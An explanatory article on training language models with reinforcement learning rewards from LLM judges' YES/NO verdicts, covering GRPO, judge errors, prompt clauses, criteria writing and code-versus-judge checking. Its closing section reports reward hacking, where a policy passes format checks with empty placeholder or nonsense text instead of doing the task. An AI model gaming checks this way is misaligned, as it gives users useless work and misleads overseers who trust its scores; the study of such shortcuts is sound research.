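# Using a language model's YES/NO verdicts as a reinforcement learning reward for soft constraints

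## Soft constraints, judges and rewards: the background

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own output. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a program gives each one a score, called the reward, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. For mathematics and programming, a short script can usually compute the reward by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests. Many ordinary requests can't be checked with a fixed rule, such as whether a letter of condolence is warm. Since 2025, several research groups have replaced the script with a second language model, which reads the response and answers a question about it with YES or NO. That answer becomes the reward.

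### One instruction, two constraints

An instruction might read, "Explain to a new tenant how to bleed a radiator. Use fewer than 100 words, and address the reader in the second person throughout." A program can easily check the word limit by splitting the response at the spaces and comparing the number of pieces with 100. The same response always gets the same result, and nobody will dispute it except over how to count hyphenated words.

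The second person is harder to check with a program, because whom a sentence addresses depends on its meaning, which rules about spelling only approximate. A program that searches every sentence for "you" or "your" rejects "Turn the valve slowly," which addresses the reader without either word. It also accepts "Some tenants just tell the landlord, 'You fix it,'" where "you" is the landlord. A programmer can add rules for both cases, but "Still cold at the top?" would then need another.

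*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) and *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) both distinguish hard constraints from soft ones. A hard constraint is one that a program can check, such as a required length or format, and the code that checks it is called a programmatic checker. Checking a soft constraint, such as one on style or tone, requires understanding meaning. Soft constraints make up a substantial share of the training set that Zhang and colleagues assembled, which has 46,536 soft constraints and 76,456 hard ones.

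Writing in the second person is an easy soft constraint to judge, because two careful readers will nearly always agree on whether a text meets it. They will agree less often about tone. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, gave "write with a funny tone" as an example of an instruction with an unclear standard, and limited their benchmark, IFEval, to instructions that code can verify. Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *InFoBench*, had the same problem with "helpful". A more capable reader can understand what a text means, but this helps little when the standard is vague, because somebody must first state the standard more precisely.

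### How a verdict becomes a reward

A judge is a language model, prompted or specially trained to give a YES or NO verdict on one criterion. A criterion is a single requirement, worded as a yes-or-no question about a response. For the radiator instruction, it could be "Does every sentence address the reader in the second person?" *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the judge receives the prompt, the response and the criterion and outputs True or False. The reward is a fixed weight for True and 0 for False, so a YES gives a reward of 1 when the weight is 1.

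The language model being trained is called the policy. It writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce a different response each time. Each response that the policy samples during training is called a rollout. In a training step on the radiator prompt, the policy samples a group of rollouts, the judge gives each a verdict, and the optimizer compares each reward with the group's average. The optimizer then raises the probability of rollouts with above-average rewards and lowers the probability of those with below-average rewards. Training repeats this process for thousands of prompts. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this method as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and used 64 rollouts per prompt; Peng and colleagues used 16.

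GRPO measures how far a rollout stands above or below its group by the group-relative advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread. Suppose the policy writes eight rollouts and the judge gives two of them a YES. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Every token of a rollout carries the same advantage, so if one stray third-person sentence earns a response a NO, the update lowers the probability of the whole response, including its good sentences. It takes many groups to show that third-person sentences are what the failing rollouts have in common.

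If all eight rollouts get the same verdict, whether YES or NO, each reward equals the mean, so each advantage is zero and the policy does not change. Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) call this "zero-variance collapse" in *MDP-GRPO*.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, showed how the size of the update depends on how many rollouts in a group succeed. They ignored two standard safeguards that limit how far a single step can move the policy. For rewards of 0 and 1, the update is then the average direction that favors the successful rollouts, minus the average direction that favors the failed ones, multiplied by the group's standard deviation. With *k* successes among *G* rollouts, that multiplier is √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*. For a group of eight, it is 0.50 at four successes, 0.33 at one and 0 at none or eight.

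How often a group is unanimous depends on how often the policy already succeeds. If each rollout succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *G* agree is *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. Fewer than 1 in 100 groups of eight are unanimous when the policy earns a YES half the time, compared with about two in three when it earns one 95% of the time. On a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick put the share at 44% for groups of eight. There is no particular reason to expect the same share for tone or style, but the formula applies to any 0-or-1 reward, so most of the sampling is wasted on a criterion that almost every rollout passes or almost every rollout fails.

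Two methods partly address the problem of unanimous groups. *DAPO* (2025) samples more prompts than it needs and discards those with unanimous groups, which keeps every batch informative but requires extra rollouts. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues sample each rollout in a group at a different level of randomness, to make agreement less likely, and add a fixed reference point to the advantage so that a unanimous group still changes the policy. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by the standard deviation, which changes how much weight easy and hard prompts receive, but unanimous groups still provide no training signal.

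### Right and wrong verdicts

The judge has been right so far, but in practice it can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a NO for a response that meets the criterion, and a false positive is a YES for a response that fails it. The other two outcomes, a YES for a response that meets the criterion and a NO for one that fails it, are correct. The invented counts below describe 200 responses to the radiator prompt that a careful person has already sorted by whether every sentence addresses the reader.

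| | Judge gives YES | Judge gives NO | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response meets the criterion | 108 (right YES) | 12 (false negatives) | 120 |
| Response fails the criterion | 20 (false positives) | 60 (right NO) | 80 |

Sensitivity is how often a response that meets the criterion gets a YES, here 108 times out of 120, or 90%. Specificity is how often a response that fails the criterion gets a NO, here 60 times out of 80, or 75%. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) calls these the true positive rate and the true negative rate.

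A single accuracy figure (168 right verdicts out of 200, or 84%) would hide the difference between the two rates. It would also change with the policy even if the judge stayed the same. If a weak policy early in training produced only 20 good responses in 200, a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would give 18 right YES verdicts and 45 false positives. Seven in ten of its YES verdicts would be wrong, compared with fewer than one in six before.

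Measuring either rate requires a reference that shows which responses truly meet the criterion. People can label responses by hand. With less manual work, *SEQUOR* (2026) had a model write two answers for each of 500 pairs of a task and a constraint, one instructed to satisfy the constraint and the other to violate it. The researchers inspected a subset by hand and reported the candidate judges' results separately for the two sets of answers. During training there is usually no reference. The advantage is computed from the verdicts alone, so a false negative lowers the probability of a good response just as a correct NO lowers that of a bad one.

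Checks written in code also produce both false negatives and false positives. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If a response puts the sentence in bold, the extra asterisks make a plain text match fail, which is a false negative. They therefore added a second, looser check, which also accepts a response if it passes after its formatting marks, first line or last line are removed. This check accepts the bolded sentence, but it also produces false positives, such as accepting a response that meets a word limit only after its first line is removed.

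### Two kinds of strictness

The looser check changes what a response must do to pass a single requirement. Whether the response must pass every requirement is a separate decision, but people discussing "strict" rewards often confuse the two.

The bar for a YES is how closely a response must meet a single criterion. If a response to the radiator prompt has ten sentences, nine of them may address the reader while the tenth reads "Tenants should keep a towel handy." That response gets a NO under a strict criterion, which allows no flaws, but might get a YES under a more lenient one that allows one slip.

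The rule for combining verdicts concerns the whole instruction. An all-or-nothing reward is 1 if every criterion gets a YES and 0 otherwise. A fractional reward is the share of criteria that get a YES. Treating the word limit as a second criterion, and assuming a judge and a word counter that make no mistakes, three responses earn the following rewards:

| Response | Strict criterion, all-or-nothing | Strict criterion, fractional | One slip allowed, all-or-nothing | One slip allowed, fractional |
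|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 words, one slip | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 112 words, no slip | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 112 words, one slip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Loosening the standard for the second-person constraint lets the short response with the slip pass, but it doesn't help the overlong response, which has no slip. Fractional reward gives the overlong response half credit however strict that standard is.

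Published papers use "strict" in different senses. Zhou and colleagues use it for the exacting version of a single check, whereas Dash and colleagues use "strict success" for passing every item on a list. IFEval reports results under both an exacting and a looser check, for individual instructions and for whole prompts. Under the exacting check, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of individual instructions, but it followed every instruction in only 76.9% of prompts. Under the looser check, the figures were 85.4% and 79.3%. Requiring every instruction to be followed lowered the scores by six to seven points, while the choice of check changed them by about two. These were mostly clear-cut requirements such as word counts and keywords. The bar for a single YES could easily matter more for something like tone, where flaws are a question of degree.

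### From test questions to rewards

Researchers first used yes/no questions about soft constraints to test models. In January 2024, Qin and colleagues split 500 instructions into 2,250 such questions and scored a model by the share answered YES. Even a minor deviation counted as NO, but a response that failed one question could still earn credit for others. They used this format partly because expert annotators agreed more on these questions than on an overall grade from 1 to 5, particularly for the harder instructions.

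The idea of turning a language model's yes or no into a reward predates that benchmark. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, asked GPT-3 whether an agent's behavior in a game or a negotiation met a user's stated objective, and converted the answer to 0 or 1. At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, applied the idea to chatbot training. Their grader judged, for example, whether a refusal contained a short apology or judgmental language. They used the grader's probability of a yes instead of the verdict itself, and added a weighted sum of these probabilities to the score from a conventional reward model for helpfulness.

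Researchers moved from testing instruction following in general to rewarding it in 2025. That June, *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) combined code checks with judge questions on style, including whether an answer was in the tone of Confucius. Peng and colleagues published a similar combination the same month, noting that the best-known earlier effort, Tülu 3, had rewarded only hard constraints. Their training raised one model from 68.4% to 84.5% on IFEval. IFEval contains no soft constraints, so the rise from 63% to 72% on CFBench, which covers a much wider range of constraint types, is probably more relevant.

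*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a project at Meta, used a judge's verdicts for both evaluation and training. Its benchmark has 1,645 prompts with criteria written by experts, and a response passes only if a judge finds that it meets every criterion. The researchers then used verdicts on the same kind of criteria as a training reward, which raised the benchmark score by 6.7 points. Because a judge also scores the benchmark, this gain measures a judge's approval.

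The strict standard that Qin and colleagues set for a test is now also used in training, as are the questions. The judge prompt that Zhang and colleagues used for their reward rules out a YES for "even minor inaccuracies" and gives the example of a text in which one sentence is not in the second person. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) uses the same rule and example.

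## Writing the criterion and the judge's prompt

Zhang and colleagues published the whole prompt that their judge receives during training. The judge is DeepSeek-V3.1 in its non-thinking mode, so it writes no reasoning before its verdict. The prompt has slots for the user's input, the policy's response and a single criterion, along with a few rules for answering. Each rule prevents a particular kind of wrong verdict but also has a drawback.

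### What each clause does

The main rule allows the judge to answer YES only if the response "entirely fulfills the condition", and "even minor inaccuracies" rule out a YES. Without this rule, the judge would have to decide each time how many flaws to tolerate, and two rollouts with the same flaw could easily get different verdicts. Qin and colleagues noted that human evaluators also find it especially hard to agree on responses that only partly meet a requirement.

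Long responses are more likely to fail the rule than short ones. If every sentence has a 2% chance of a slip, a response of ten sentences has no slips 82% of the time, and one of forty sentences only 45% of the time. The policy can therefore earn more YES verdicts just by writing shorter responses.

The word "inaccuracies" is also a poor fit for many criteria. A response to the radiator prompt may address the reader in every sentence and still give the wrong direction for turning the valve. It meets the second-person criterion, but the judge's prompt also requires the text to be "entirely accurate", so a judge could answer NO. "Any departure from the criterion" would be safer wording, though it wouldn't help much with tone, where it is unclear whether one brisk sentence in a warm letter counts as a departure.

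The prompt's example, a text with one sentence that is not in the second person, shows the judge how small a "minor" flaw can be. It suits criteria that apply to each sentence separately but gives less guidance on criteria like humor, which depend on the whole text. It also leaves open whether "Turn the valve slowly" uses the second person, since the "you" is unspoken. Qin and colleagues added worked examples to a nearly identical prompt and saw no significant improvement, possibly because the questions varied so much and the answers were so simple. They did not report testing the second-person example by itself.

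The judge must also answer NO if the response "provides no information that could be utilized to judge" the criterion. The example given is a question about whether the second sentence is a compound sentence, when the text has only one sentence. Without this rule, the policy could earn a YES by leaving out whatever is hard to write, since "Every joke in the response is about fruit" is technically true of a response without jokes.

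The clause produces false negatives when the missing content was optional. For example, a response that names no tool complies with the criterion "If the response names a tool, does it explain what the tool is?", but the clause requires the judge to answer NO. Training on such verdicts would push the policy to name and explain a tool, such as a radiator key, even when the response doesn't need one.

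Another clause limits the judge to the given criterion and excludes "other requirements" in the input. Without it, a judge that sees the radiator prompt's word limit might also answer NO on the second-person criterion because the response is too long. An all-or-nothing reward would be 0 either way, but a fractional reward would be reduced twice for the same failure.

A judge that sees each criterion in isolation can approve a response that misses the task altogether. In an example from Qin and colleagues, the task was to write an eviction notice for a tenant named John Smith, but the response only slightly reworded the instruction. GPT-4 answered YES when asked whether the notice included the tenant's name, although the correct answer was NO because there was no notice. The prompt had no clause about ignoring other requirements, and such a clause makes the YES easier to defend. The list of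 criteria therefore needs an item for the task itself, such as "Is the response an eviction notice?"

Finally, the judge must return YES or NO "without any additional text". A program can then read the verdict by comparing it with two strings, and the judge generates very little text, which saves compute over the many verdicts needed in training. Zhang and colleagues sampled six rollouts per prompt, so their 46,536 soft constraints required about 280,000 verdicts for each of five passes through the data.

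A judge limited to a one-word answer can't write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. When answering in one word, GPT-4 accepted a 17-character string as having exactly 20 characters. A one-word answer also doesn't show which sentence led to a NO, so a researcher who suspects a false negative has to guess the cause.

### Where the wording came from

Most of this prompt comes from the one Qin and colleagues wrote for InFoBench. The rules for YES and NO and both illustrations are almost word for word the same. Zhang and colleagues replaced "question" with "Criteria Item" and turned the second-person illustration from a question into a statement, but left the compound-sentence illustration as a question. They don't name a source next to the prompt, although InFoBench is one of their seven instruction-following benchmarks.

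The InFoBench version lacks the clauses about other requirements and additional text. The clause about other requirements probably became necessary because the judge now receives more text. Qin and colleagues left the user's instruction out of the prompt because they assumed the questions already covered it. Their "Input" was only the material to work on, such as a post about avocados that needed a title. *Rubrics to Tokens* reuses the newer prompt with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and puts the user's whole prompt, including every other constraint, in the same slot. It corrects a misspelling in the final paragraph of the judge's prompt but keeps that paragraph's ungrammatical "do NOT affect by other requirements".

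*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents another training method that borrows from InFoBench. It uses the InFoBench description of a NO, almost unchanged, to define the lowest score on a graded scale.

Qin and colleagues wrote their prompt to evaluate finished models, and a judge that is much too harsh or too lenient can still be useful for comparing them. They graded six models with one version of GPT-4 and then with a newer version. The newer judge scored every model four to six percentage points lower, but the ranking stayed the same. In training, however, the optimizer acts on individual verdicts, so it may reinforce different rollouts when the judge is replaced, even if the prompt stays the same.

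InFoBench's crowdworkers could mark a question UNKNOWN if they didn't know enough to answer it, and Qin and colleagues excluded those answers. Neither version of the judge's prompt includes this option. A training program could treat UNKNOWN as a missing reward and drop the rollout, but with only YES and NO, it can't distinguish the judge's guesses from its confident verdicts.

### Reasoning, grouping and context

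Anyone adapting this prompt has to decide whether the judge should output an explanation as well as a verdict, how many criteria it should apply at once, and what its prompt should include besides the response. There is little published evidence on these choices.

He and colleagues trained their judge on expert evaluations that give a short justification before each answer. For a criterion requiring bold, italic and underlined headers, the expert noted that the headers were bold but neither italic nor underlined, and then answered no. Writing the justification first makes the judge look for specific evidence and lets a person review a disputed verdict, but the judge has to generate a sentence or more of text for every criterion. He and colleagues did not compare the same judge with and without justifications, so it is unclear how much of its accuracy comes from them.

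Using only YES/NO verdicts for the reward and requesting explanations for a small sample takes less compute than requesting an explanation every time. The explanations might not reflect how the judge reached the original verdicts, but they could still reveal a criterion that it regularly misreads.

Qin and colleagues tried three ways of asking GPT-4 the questions about a response: all at once, each in a separate conversation, and one after another in a single conversation, where GPT-4 could see its earlier answers. The last worked best, but they didn't publish by how much. Part of the advantage may come from the questions themselves, which often build on each other. For the avocado post, the first question is whether the text is a post title, the second is whether it is appealing as one, and the third is whether it suits the post.

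Training systems have nevertheless used both of the other approaches. Zhang and colleagues judge each criterion in a separate call, while He and colleagues put the whole list in one call, and the judge returns an answer for each item plus an overall YES or NO.

Separate calls keep a mistake on one criterion from influencing the next, and they can run in parallel. However, the judge has to process the response again for every criterion, which takes a lot of compute when responses are long. A single call avoids this repetition but lets verdicts affect each other, and the overall answer may contradict the individual ones. It is safer for a program to compute the overall result from the separate answers. For training, separate calls seem the better default because they isolate errors, but this is a judgment about risk, and Qin and colleagues' limited evidence favors asking in sequence.

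How much context the judge needs depends on the criterion. A judge can usually decide from the text alone whether it addresses the reader, but it needs to see the post to decide whether a title suits it. He et al. give the judge the entire conversation. They have to, because the dialogues in two of their three categories average about 8 and 11 turns, and some criteria depend on earlier turns. For example, one criterion is whether the response replaced two hiking trails from the previous turn, which no judge could determine from the final response alone. When a criterion makes sense without the instruction, leaving the instruction out keeps the judge from considering its other requirements.

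None of the judge prompts described here includes a reference answer. For a mathematics problem, a reference shows the one correct result, but a warm letter of condolence can take many forms, and a judge that compares responses with a sample letter may mark down those that are warm in a different way. A reference could still help with a criterion about content, such as whether a summary includes a document's main finding, but these papers did not test this.

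### Who writes the criteria

For InFoBench, one subject expert wrote each instruction and its questions, and a second expert checked them. They continued until both agreed that the instruction sounded natural and that each question was clear and covered a single requirement. He et al. had the same annotator write both the prompt and its criteria, up to 20 per prompt, so that the criteria would match what the prompt's writer meant. Other people then reviewed them in several rounds. Writing criteria by hand this way is practical for a benchmark of 500 or 1,645 prompts, but much less so for a training set of tens of thousands.

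The usual alternative is to have a language model derive the criteria from the instruction. *XIFBench* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, did this with GPT-4o, and two annotators independently reviewed the criteria for a tenth of the instructions. Among other things, they checked whether the instruction explicitly stated each criterion. That check matters even more in training, because a criterion the model invented rewards the policy for something the user never asked for.

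He and colleagues measured how closely generated criteria match those of experts. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on thousands of expert-written lists and compared its output with lists that it had not seen, using another language model to match items by meaning. Precision is the share of generated criteria that the expert also wrote, and recall is the share of the expert's criteria that the generator also produced. The F1 score combines the two:

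F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score was 0.639 before fine-tuning and 0.790 after. If precision and recall were equal, 0.790 would mean that about one in five generated criteria had no counterpart in the expert's list and about one in five expert criteria were missing. For a prompt with seven criteria, that is one or two missing items. The model gets no reward for meeting a constraint whose criterion is missing, and a response that did everything the user asked can lose an all-or-nothing reward because of an invented criterion. Some of the unmatched criteria may be reasonable but overlooked by the expert, so the real error rate is probably somewhat lower.

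Viswanathan and colleagues kept the same generator but changed the procedure for writing the list of yes/no questions. They wanted each question to be objective and cover one aspect of quality, and the list to be complete enough that a response is acceptable if and only if every answer is yes. In the direct method, a model reads the instruction and writes the list. In their candidate-based method, four small models of different sizes first answer the instruction, producing responses of varying quality. A larger model then reads these responses and lists the ways a response could fail, giving each item a weight from 0 to 100 for its importance.

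They compared the two kinds of checklist by hand on 50 of the easier InFoBench instructions and with GPT-4o on all 500. The figures are percentages.

| | Direct, by hand | Candidate-based, by hand | Direct, GPT-4o | Candidate-based, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows naturally from the instruction | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 85.1 |
| Objective | 88.5 | 91.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 |
| Comprehensive | 74.0 | 82.0 | 69.2 | 64.8 |
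| One aspect per item | 68.0 | 90.0 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| Chosen as the better list | 38.0 | 56.0 | 40.6 | 51.2 |

The candidate-based lists were rated better overall in both evaluations, and training on them also gave somewhat better results. On completeness, they scored higher than the direct lists in the human check but lower in GPT-4o's. The largest gain in the human check was in limiting each item to one aspect, from 68% to 90%, whereas GPT-4o rated both methods at about 99%. The two checks covered different sets of instructions, but the gap suggests that GPT-4o overlooks many criteria that combine two requirements, so it would be unwise to rely on a model alone to find them.

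Even a good checklist can omit a requirement that seems too obvious to mention. In early experiments, Viswanathan and colleagues found that training on checklists sometimes led a model to write an overview of the response instead of the response itself. They added an item to every checklist to check that the response addresses the request directly and that its tone fits the context, although putting two questions in one item breaks their own rule.

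Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, had GPT-5 write criteria from the prompt alone, before the policy generated any rollouts. Every rollout for a prompt is judged by the same criteria, so rewards within a group are comparable. Weng, Hu and colleagues also asked GPT-5 for criteria that distinguish between acceptable responses. This helps avoid groups in which every rollout gets the same verdict, but it may encourage GPT-5 to go beyond what the user requested. For training a model to follow instructions, the test of explicitness in *XIFBench* should probably take priority.

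The choice of generator seems to matter only moderately. Weng and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, and kept the same judge. The score from the criteria alone fell from 77.0 to 75.0 on RewardBench v2, which tests whether a scorer prefers better responses, and from 54.4 to 51.3 on the part of that benchmark about following precise instructions. They did not repeat the training with Qwen's criteria.

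### Repairing bad criteria

Criteria written by experts can still be unclear. Qin and colleagues took 50 InFoBench instructions and had three experts answer each instruction's questions about responses from five models. For 30% to 40% of the questions, one expert disagreed with the other two on at least two of the five responses. The questions below are from InFoBench, slightly shortened, and the repairs are only suggestions.

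| Problem | Original question | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | Is the text appealing as a post title? | Does the title tell the reader what the post advises? |
| Compound | Does every day of the painting challenge include a particular task along with a difficulty level? | Does every day include a particular task? Does every day state a difficulty level? |
| Conditional on something absent | Is each date idea unique, each catering to a different budget range? | Does each idea include an estimated cost? Is each estimated cost in a different price range? Is each idea a different activity? |

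"Appealing" has no fixed standard, so the judge has to supply one. The repair replaces the word with a quality that two readers can check against the post, but that quality is only one meaning of "appealing". If the user wanted a witty title, the policy would learn to write informative titles instead. The person who wrote the instruction has to choose the meaning, because a generator can't reliably determine which one was intended. When no single question captures the quality, several narrower ones may come closer, but a response can pass them all and still fall short. For example, a condolence letter might mention the person who died and offer help but still sound cold.

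The compound question led GPT-4 to wrongly answer YES for a response that gave a painting task for each of the seven days but no difficulty levels. With separate questions, the difficulty levels get their own verdict. Splitting the question doubles the requirement's weight in a fractional reward, but the designer can correct this by halving the weight of each part.

In the third case, the instruction asked for an estimated cost for each idea. The response described some ideas as affordable or more expensive but gave no estimates. GPT-4 again answered YES, even though the prompt already required a NO when there was nothing to judge by. The repair adds a first question about whether the response gives the costs. If it doesn't, the question about price ranges should also get a NO. The prompt's NO clause gives the right result this time because the instruction required the costs.

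A criterion about optional content needs a different fix. For example, "If the response names a tool, does it explain what the tool is?" can become "Is the response free of tools that it names but does not explain?" A response that names no tools then gets a YES, and the judge doesn't have to decide whether the condition applies.

Qin and colleagues' measure of disagreement is also a quick way to test a new criterion before training. Three people can answer the question for five sample responses, preferably including some borderline ones. If they disagree on two or more, the wording probably needs more work, since the same ambiguity would affect the judge's verdict on every rollout.

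## Which constraints to check with code and which with a judge

Code should check a constraint when a fixed rule captures everything the constraint requires, and a judge should check the rest. For a word limit, for example, code is faster and more reliable than a judge and costs almost nothing to run. Training experiments support this division, but they also show that a policy can learn to pass code checks without doing the task.

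### How the two checkers differ

A code check always gives the same result for the same response, but a judge usually samples its answer at random, so a borderline response can get a YES on one run and a NO on the next. The verdict also depends on the choice of model. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides constraints between code and a judge. The paper treats a verdict about meaning as valid only for the model and settings that produced it.

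Code can give consistent verdicts that are wrong. Peng and colleagues had a language model write a Python function for each hard constraint in their training set, then read through the functions and found almost no errors. Yet an example in one of their code-generation prompts counts the word "huge" by searching for those four letters, so it would also count "hugely". Errors in code often happen this way, because the rule tests spelling, which usually but not always matches what the user meant.

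A judge would rarely confuse "huge" with "hugely", but it may well miscount how often either word appears. Peng and colleagues used QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering, as a judge. It did particularly badly on length and keyword constraints, which are among the easiest to check with code.

The judge is also much slower than code, which can count words in a tiny fraction of a second. In the same project, QwQ-32B took about 180 seconds on eight H800 GPUs to score a batch of 512 rollouts. That was roughly 80% of a training step, leaving about 45 seconds for everything else, including generating the rollouts and updating the policy. The judge assessed all the soft constraints on a response in one call. Separate calls for each constraint would have raised the total from 512 to nearly 2,500 per batch. The researchers also trained a smaller judge, which cut the scoring time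 to 120 seconds on a single GPU.

The main advantage of a judge is that it can check constraints that code can't. About 77.7% of the constraints in Peng and colleagues' training set are soft, so code alone would leave most of the set's constraints unchecked. The exact share depends on which constraints count as soft. Their description of the method lists format as a hard constraint, but their dataset statistics count it as soft because Python can't easily check some formats, such as a hierarchical structure.

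### Code, judge or both

Before training anything, Peng and colleagues compared the options on the IFBench benchmark. Each item has an instruction and two responses, and the checker has to pick the one that follows the instruction better. In some pairs, the worse response violates only hard constraints (length, format or keywords), and in others only soft ones (style or content). The figures are percentages of correct choices.

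| Checker | Hard | Soft | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6 | 13.2 | 48.6 |
| QwQ-32B only | 31.5 | 48.1 | 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct only | 19.7 | 45.3 | 28.6 |
| Code for hard, QwQ-32B for soft | 61.3 | 48.1 | 58.1 |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the very low scores presumably mean that ties count as errors. Code that can't assess style gives both responses the same score, which is a tie. Likewise, the judge's 31.5% on hard constraints probably reflects frequent ties rather than a preference for the worse response two times in three. Ties would still be a problem in training, because a group of rollouts with equal rewards gives GRPO no learning signal.

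The combined checker does about as well on each kind of constraint as the better of its two parts. Its overall score is close to its score on hard constraints, so most of the pairs apparently test hard constraints. Most constraints in the training data are soft, so the judge matters more there than it does for the overall score.

Peng and colleagues then trained the same model, Tülu 3 SFT, with different rewards. Multi-IF tests how well a model follows instructions given over several turns and in several languages, and its column shows the score on the third turn.

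| Reward during training | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Code for hard, judge for soft | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| Judge for everything | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| Judge for soft, hard unchecked | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Code for hard, soft unchecked | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |

Checking the hard constraints with the judge instead of code lowered scores by two to three points on each benchmark. The measured reward also rose faster with the judge alone, possibly because a judge is easier to exploit than code.

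Removing the judge hurt performance far more. The model trained only on code checks improved the least on IFEval, even though code can check every constraint in that benchmark, and it finished four points below the starting model on CFBench. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because the code checks gave no reward for more than three quarters of the constraints. The comparison therefore partly reflects how much feedback the model got, as well as what kind.

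Oddly, the model trained with the judge on soft constraints alone did better on IFEval than the one trained with code on hard constraints. This may be partly because the soft constraints given to the judge included format constraints, which IFEval also tests.

Peng and colleagues used IFEval to choose which version of each trained model to keep, so the IFEval scores are probably somewhat inflated for all of them. They also report one score per arrangement with no measure of variation, so a gap of one or two points could be chance. The loss from dropping the judge is too large for this to matter much, but the benefit of moving hard constraints from the judge to code is less certain.

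Checking the hard constraints with code also doesn't make up for a poor judge of the soft ones. When code checked the hard constraints and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct replaced QwQ-32B as the judge of the soft ones, the IFEval score was 76.9%, compared with 81.7% when QwQ-32B judged both kinds.

### Judges compared with an exact checker

Peng and colleagues couldn't measure how much harm the judge's mistakes did, because the soft constraints had no exact answer. Dash and colleagues avoided this problem by giving a judge constraints that code can check. They trained Command R7B, a small Cohere model, on 56,339 prompts whose constraints all come from the 25 types in IFEval. DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist, and the judge gave a verdict on each item without access to the code or the official list of constraints. For comparison, the researchers also trained the model with the exact checker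 as the reward.

The starting model scored 73.89% on IFEval. After 500 training steps, it scored 84.20% with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, 85.00% with the larger GPT-OSS-120B, and 88.92% with code checks. The smaller judge therefore produced about 69% of the improvement that code did, and the larger one about 74%.

This is encouraging for constraints that have no exact checker, but the share could be quite different for tone or style. Judges are bad at counting, so they might do better on soft constraints than they did here. But readers also disagree more about tone than about a word limit. The test also favored code, because the same family of rules supplied the reward and scored the benchmark.

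To find out what happened to the rest of the improvement, Dash and colleagues varied the judge and the source of the checklists separately. These runs lasted only 200 steps, and the figures are again IFEval scores. In the last row, the judge received the official constraints stored with the training data.

| Source of the checklist | GPT-OSS-20B as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The policy before training | 75.07 | 80.97 |
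| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.41 | 84.00 |
| The true constraints | 85.90 | 86.58 |

Training with code for the same number of steps gave 87.20%. Training with the larger judge and DeepSeek-R1's checklists gave 3.20 points less. Replacing those checklists with the true constraints recovered 2.58 points, so flawed checklists caused about four fifths of the loss and the judge's errors caused the remaining 0.62 points. With the smaller judge, flawed checklists lowered the score by 3.49 points and the judge's errors lowered it by 1.30.

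The two problems also affect each other. Switching to the larger judge raised the score by 5.90 points with the worst checklists but only 0.68 with the true constraints. A stronger judge can apparently make up for some badly written criteria, perhaps because its prompt also includes the user's instruction. A weak judge can cancel the benefit of a good checklist. When the untrained policy judged responses against DeepSeek-R1's checklists, the trained model scored 73.83%, which is no improvement.

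If the judge is already as good as GPT-OSS-120B, improving the criteria is likely to help more than finding a better judge.

### Passing the code without doing the task

A code check can be correct and still reward a useless response. *IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an instruction to write a blog post title in double angle brackets, like `<<title>>`. The code only looks for a pair of double angle brackets, so the policy can pass by returning the literal text `<<title>>`.

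This also happened in their training runs. One prompt asked for the sentiment of a restaurant review, in capital letters, with at least two passages in italics and fewer than three uses of the letter "y". The policy answered, "IT IS *ITALIC TEXT* OF *TEXT* IS SO *TEXT* OF THE DAY". The answer meets all three formal requirements but has nothing to do with the review.

Guo and colleagues measured the problem with trap prompts that invite known shortcuts, such as copying a placeholder or repeating a word to reach a required length. The results on these prompts didn't affect the reward, so the policy had no incentive to avoid detection. When scripts were the only source of reward, the policy took a shortcut on up to 65.7% of the trap prompts. The rate was 7.6% in the full system, which also has a judge decide whether each response fulfills the purpose of the instruction. Ordinary benchmark scores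 don't reflect this difference. Without the purpose check, a model scored 90.0% on IFEval despite taking many shortcuts, because IFEval relies on the same kind of scripts.

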